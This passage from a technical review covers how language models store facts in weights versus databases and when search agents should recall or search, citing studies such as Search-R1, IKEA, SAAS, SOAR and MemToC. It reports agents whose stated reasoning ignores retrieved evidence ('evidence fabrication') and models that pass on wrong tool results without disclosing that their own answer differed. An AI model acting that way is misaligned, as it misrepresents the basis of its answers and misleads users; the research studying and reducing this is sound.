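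A deletion experiment used data on 200 invented authors and removed 5% of it. After the database entries were deleted, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never trained on those facts (p = 0.31), and the model's general usefulness didn't fall. NPO, a method that trains the weights to forget, also passed the test (p = 0.14), but it lowered a usefulness score from 0.60 to 0.45.

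Real facts are harder to delete. With its database switched off, the model in the table still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences. Some of these answers are easy to guess from the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. The model may therefore still produce a fact after its entry is removed.

### Which facts to move out

Zhao and colleagues also tried moving only some of the facts to the database. They ranked each fact by how much a lookup reduced the loss. Lookups helped a lot with the birth date of a little-known doctor, but hardly at all with the fact that Kagoshima District is in Kagoshima Prefecture, which is clear from the name. In their 176-million-parameter model, moving the half of the facts that benefited most from lookups raised FactScore from 10.1 to 26.1. Moving all of them raised it to 30.6, so most of the benefit came from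 the facts that are hardest to learn.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) puts common knowledge in a small core model that is always active and rare knowledge in a large bank of extra parameters. A retriever fetches parameters from the bank according to the topic of the text. Because each set of extra parameters trains mainly on related documents, it can memorise rare facts without other topics overwriting them. The model doesn't have to read long passages, but the facts are still in weights, so a developer can't correct one by editing a line of text.

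### What is lost when facts leave the weights

Without its database, the lookup model's accuracy on T-REx is 13.5 points lower than that of an ordinary model of the same size. In 50 T-REx examples that Zhao and colleagues inspected, 64% of the lookups matched exactly, and 10% failed because the database had no suitable entry. When a lookup fails, the model may receive the word "unknown" and continue writing from there, which it hasn't been trained to do.

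The method also requires more computation and time. Annotating the corpus took about 1.5 times as much computation as training an ordinary model on it, and training with lookups took 1.7 times as much. In use, the model takes 2.2 times as long per token.

Much of what people learn from text doesn't fit into an entity, a relation and a value. An explanation of why one government replaced another, for example, isn't a single value that a database can return, as a prime minister's name is. Zhao and colleagues don't try to move that kind of knowledge out of the weights.

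It is unclear whether a model that stores fewer facts understands language less well. Across five tests of general understanding, the lookup model scored 37.8% and the ordinary one 37.7%. Random guessing would score 30.7%, so a loss would be hard to detect in models this small. Gu and colleagues' finding that readers do better with answers from their pretraining data suggests that there might be a loss.

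A model needs some knowledge in its weights to write a useful lookup. If a sentence mentions "the current occupant of Number 10", the model has to link that phrase to the UK prime minister before it can look up the name.

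## Deciding question by question whether to recall or search

For each question, a system can answer from its weights if they store the fact reliably, and search if they don't. It is hard to tell which case applies because the system has to choose before it has any search results.

### Popular and rare subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested a simple way to choose between recall and search. They built PopQA, the question set used in several experiments above, from about 14,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. They turned the facts into questions using templates for 16 relationships, such as who directed a film or where somebody was born. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

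Without retrieval, models did better on popular subjects for almost every relationship, and larger models improved mostly on those subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with one retrieved passage beat GPT-3 on these questions.

For questions about popular subjects, a retrieved passage often didn't help and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows how GPT-3's answers across PopQA changed when it received the top passage from Contriever, a dense retriever.

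| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

GPT-3 scored 34% from memory and 41% with retrieval, while a system that always picked the better option for each question would have scored 51%. The retrieved passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer, but in only 14% of the cases where it made a right answer wrong, so most of these new errors came from failed searches.

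Mallen and colleagues' rule, Adaptive Retrieval, retrieves a passage only if the subject's popularity is below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each relationship, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on a development set. The best version, which had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best system that used the same method for every question. Smaller models gained little because their memory was rarely more reliable than a search.

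Popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows, and it doesn't show whether a fact has changed. The prime minister of the UK is a popular subject, so a rule based on popularity would probably have the model answer from memory even after a new prime minister had taken office.

### When a search is worth it

Let m be the probability of a right answer from memory and r the probability of a right answer with a search. Let c be the cost of searching, expressed as the accuracy a developer would give up to avoid the delay and expense. The system should search when

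r − m > c

Suppose half the questions are about popular subjects and half about rare ones. The probabilities below are invented, but they average to GPT-3's 34% and 41%.

| Subjects | m | r | r − m | Choice if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 | Recall |
| Rare | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.22 | Search |

A system that chooses separately for each half is 45% accurate. If we subtract 5 points for every search, it scores 42.5%, compared with 36% for a system that always searches and 34% for one that never does.

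Here m is the probability of being right, which can differ from the model's confidence. In spring 2026, a model might have answered the prime minister question correctly with probability 0.9 from memory and 0.85 after a search, so it should have recalled the answer. After 20 July, the probability from memory drops to zero, but the weights are the same and the model is as confident as before. It needs a clue other than its confidence that a search is necessary, such as today's date and the knowledge that prime ministers change.

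Newer models have a higher m than GPT-3. By Calderon and colleagues' figures, Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 84% of facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 60% from the least-viewed. If searching led to the right answer 75% of the time, it would therefore still help with rare subjects but hurt with popular ones. Searching is clearly better when a small model is asked about obscure facts, as in Fang and colleagues' test on SimpleQA.

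### Learning to search from the final answer

Search agents can learn when to search instead of following a fixed rule. *Search-R1*, which later methods often use as a baseline, trains them by reinforcement learning:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason first and to search if it lacks some knowledge. It can search several times or not at all.
2. The model attempts many questions. Whenever it writes a query, the system inserts the top three passages from Wikipedia.
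3. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes the model's choices in successful attempts more probable and its choices in failed ones less probable.

One common algorithm, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same question and scores attempt i by comparing its reward with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

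Suppose an agent attempts the prime minister question four times in spring 2026. It answers "Starmer" twice from memory and once after searching, and on the fourth attempt it copies a wrong name from an irrelevant passage. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each right attempt scores +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training therefore reinforces each recalled answer as much as the one found by searching. If all four attempts are right, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question.

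Joint training has the same ambiguity, but a search agent has even more freedom, since it also decides whether any passages arrive.

*Search-R1* also includes a comparison with models trained on the same questions but without a search engine. The table shows exact match scores for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Question set | Trained and tested without search | Trained and tested with search |
|---|---|---|
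| Natural Questions (used in training) | 29.7 | 48.0 |
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 24.2 | 43.3 |
| TriviaQA | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | 20.2 | 45.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | 29.6 | 43.2 |
| Mean | 27.6 | 43.1 |

Search helps on every dataset, including the five not used in training. The gain is largest on PopQA, which has many rare subjects, and smallest on TriviaQA, where the model already recalls most.

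With this reward, agents tend to search far more than needed. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on final answers, and by step 50 it searched in almost every attempt. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. Yet the share of questions a model could answer without searching rose during training, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A likely reason for the excess is that searching helps with hard questions and doesn't reduce the reward on easy ones.

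Agents don't always use the results of their searches. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether an agent's reasoning depended on the text it retrieved. For an agent trained with Search-R1, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the reasoning didn't depend on that text in 24.1% of wrong responses and 7.6% of right ones. The researchers call this "evidence fabrication" and attribute it to a reward that is the same whether the agent recalls an answer or reads it. But the judge ignored whether answers were correct, so the 7.6% may include responses based on facts the agent remembered.

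Huang and colleagues' remedy is to give the agent both the search results for each query and its own answer to that query, which it writes without seeing the rest of the conversation. The agent then states which source it is using, and receives an extra reward if its final answer matches that source. The overall fabrication rate of a 3-billion-parameter agent fell from 16.1% to 4.1%, and its average exact match was 41.4%, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1.

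They also gave the agent misleading passages in 5% of the training examples, using questions it could answer from memory. Average accuracy for 7-billion-parameter agents fell by 3.9 points with Search-R1 and by 1.9 with SOAR. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose by about 2 points, which fits the earlier finding that readers memorise more when their training passages are poor.

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that adding a direct reward for good retrieval lowered performance. Some developers reward extra searching. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, which rewards retrying, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls.

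### Rewarding answers from memory

IKEA, a 2025 method, gives a bonus for right answers that use fewer searches, and a tiny reward for wrong answers if the model searched.

| Final answer | No search | One search | Two searches | Three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This reward penalizes searching, as c does in the rule above. The expected reward is 1.6m for recalling and 1.4r + 0.05(1 − r) for searching once. If r is 0.8, searching is better only when m is below 0.71, so a search must improve accuracy by at least about 9 points to be worthwhile.

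The training questions matter as much as the reward. IKEA's training set had equal numbers of questions that the model could sometimes answer from memory and questions that it never could. With this mixture, a 3-billion-parameter agent scored 48.4% exact match. It scored 43.3% when trained only on the easy questions, because it searched too little, and 41.9% when trained only on the hard ones.

A 7-billion-parameter version of IKEA scored 50.1% with 0.91 searches per question, compared with 45.0% and 1.85 searches for Search-R1. IKEA also searched less on question sets that neither agent had trained on. On PopQA, IKEA scored 56.0% with 0.83 searches, and Search-R1 scored 55.4% with 1.38. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, IKEA scored 41.6% with 1.16 searches, and Search-R1 scored 29.0% with 2.57.

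It is less clear that IKEA decides question by question. The 7-billion-parameter agent did search about half as often on easy PopQA questions as on hard ones (0.56 versus 1.09 searches per question). But the 3-billion-parameter agent had learned to search almost exactly once whether the question was easy or hard. Removing the bonus and the tiny reward raised that agent's searches from 1.07 to 1.86 per question but left its accuracy at 48.6%, so these rewards reduced searching without improving accuracy.

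When Huang and colleagues retrained both methods with 7-billion-parameter base models, IKEA averaged 40.2% and Search-R1 41.5%. IKEA scored higher on all three sets of single-fact questions, but on Bamboogle, where questions combine several facts, it scored 31.9% and Search-R1 scored 41.1%. IKEA's bonus for searching less may discourage the second or third search that such questions need.

A fixed charge for each search can fail completely. When Tang and colleagues tried one, the agent also stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. Their own method adjusts the penalty to what the agent can currently do:

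1. The agent attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled.
2. If at least two attempts without search are right, every search on that question incurs a penalty.
3. If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest that any right attempt needed.
4. In all other cases, searching is free.

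The penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer, so the agent can't gain by skipping the search and answering wrongly. It also starts only after the agent has learned to search well. The next table gives averages over seven question sets for agents with 7 billion parameters. A language model judged the answers. The last column gives the share of questions answerable from memory on which the agent searched anyway.

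| Method | Accuracy, % | Searches per question | Unnecessary searching, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9 | 1.25 | 82.8 |
| StepSearch | 47.6 | 1.69 | 99.9 |
| HiPRAG | 49.8 | 2.19 | 100.0 |
| SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 | 45.9 |

SAAS is nearly as accurate as the most accurate method and makes less than half as many searches, but it still searches on almost half the questions it could answer from memory. Accuracy in a 3-billion-parameter agent fell from 45.8% to 42.8% when Tang and colleagues estimated what the agent knew before training and did not update that estimate as it trained.

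Language models can't answer some questions by either recall or search. *BAPO* (2026) therefore rewards an agent for answering "I don't know" when none of its attempts at a question is right.

### Storing what the agent found

*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent to memorise what it retrieves, so that it won't have to search for it again. After a successful search, a second model uses the retrieved documents to write a solution that contains no searches. If that solution is correct, the agent trains on it. Corpus-Invariant Tuning does the opposite, penalising a reader for learning the passages it is given.

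The correct attempt with the fewest searches also earns a bonus, equal to twice the variance in the number of searches, up to a limit. If four correct attempts use 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches, the variance is 0.5, so the attempt without a search earns up to 1 extra point. If all four use the same number, there is no bonus, because the agent hasn't shown that it can answer correctly with fewer.

The table shows accuracy, again graded by a language model, with searches per question in brackets. R1-Searcher, the team's earlier method, has neither the bonus nor the memorising.

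| Question set | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | R1-Searcher++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 62.2 (3.12) | 62.2 (2.18) | 64.2 (1.44) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (used in training) | 50.0 (3.71) | 63.4 (2.23) | 64.4 (1.18) |
| Bamboogle | 56.0 (3.25) | 54.4 (2.17) | 59.2 (1.74) |
| MuSiQue | 26.0 (3.61) | 31.4 (2.61) | 32.8 (2.06) |

The new method uses 34% and 47% fewer searches than R1-Searcher on the two familiar sets, but only about 20% fewer on the unfamiliar ones. This would be expected if the agent had stored facts that mostly help with questions like those in training. The gains in accuracy are small. The 4.8-point gain on Bamboogle amounts to six of its 125 questions, and the new method's F1 is slightly lower than R1-Searcher's on the other three sets.

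Removing the memorising step lowered accuracy on MuSiQue from 32.8% to 29.4% but hardly changed the number of searches (2.06 and 2.09), which doesn't support the idea that stored facts replace searches. The step may help mainly by giving the agent more examples of good reasoning. With live web search, R1-Searcher++ was more accurate than R1-Searcher on Bamboogle (76.0% versus 68.8%) but used almost the same number of searches.

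Song and colleagues assume that the retrieved text is entirely correct. Even if it is, the facts can change later, and an agent that has learned to search less is less likely to retrieve the updated ones.

### When memory and a tool disagree

An agent that has searched may still have to choose between the result and its own memory. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri compared models' own answers with those from tools. They tested models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found that the two answers differed on 49.8% of test items on average. Most of the tests were in mathematics and science, so many of these conflicts concern calculations rather than stored facts. Neither prompting nor retrieval-based remedies resolved the conflicts reliably.

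Disagreement alone doesn't show which source is right, and the substitution tests only measure which source a model follows. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 542 factual questions. They first asked each model for its best guess without a tool, then repeated the question with a correct tool result, a plausible wrong one, an error message or no result. With three wordings of the instructions, this makes 6,504 test cases.

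The table shows four chat models before and after fine-tuning on examples in which half the tool results were wrong. The two rows for each model cover slightly different questions.

| Model | Keeps a right answer against a wrong tool, % | Follows a right tool when its own answer is wrong, % | Repeats a wrong tool result when both are wrong, % | Declines to answer after a tool error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
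| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 31.6 | 92.8 | 78.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 99.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 26.9 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 80.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.3 | 97.7 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 73.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 53.4 | 57.9 | 37.6 | 16.2 |

Before fine-tuning, all four models usually followed the tool, whether it was right or wrong. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, kept its correct answer only 21% of the time.

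Fine-tuning made Llama and Gemma better at choosing between the sources, but it mostly made Mistral rely on tools less. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the tool is right. Among conflicts in which one source is right, if that source is the tool 90% of the time, fine-tuning lowers Mistral's accuracy from about 78% to 57%. By the same calculation, fine-tuning helps Mistral only if the tool is right in fewer than about 60% of these conflicts. A second training method, which teaches a model to prefer the right answer to a wrong one, succeeded only with Llama and Gemma, and with smaller gains.

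Fine-tuning and prompting methods that helped models resist wrong results usually also made them less likely to decline to answer when a tool failed or a question had no answer. This happened in 19 of 20 combinations of model and method. It isn't always harmful, since a model that receives an error message may still recall the correct answer, but it may also make one up.

The share of right answers that a model kept also varied by 7 to 15 points with the wording of the instructions. Only one of the eight fine-tuned models, a version of Gemma, met Varlamov and colleagues' standard for success under every wording. When the researchers presented the same wrong value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen followed it 35 points less often and Llama 11 points less often, while the other models showed no clear change. Tests that use edited passages may therefore underestimate how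 often some models follow wrong results from a search tool.

Calling a tool can cause errors. In one of Varlamov and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B made a valid call 99.2% of the time when the system specified the tool and its format, but only 32.8% of the time when the model could choose freely. Other researchers described a "tool-use tax" in 2026, finding that when a problem contained related but irrelevant details, errors caused by the tool-calling format often outweighed the tool's benefit. In the rule for when to search, these errors lower r, so searching can be a bad choice even if the right passage is easy to find.

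Users may have no way of noticing when a tool result conflicts with the model's own answer. Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had given a wrong tool result as its answer, and none of the responses mentioned that the model had answered differently without the tool.
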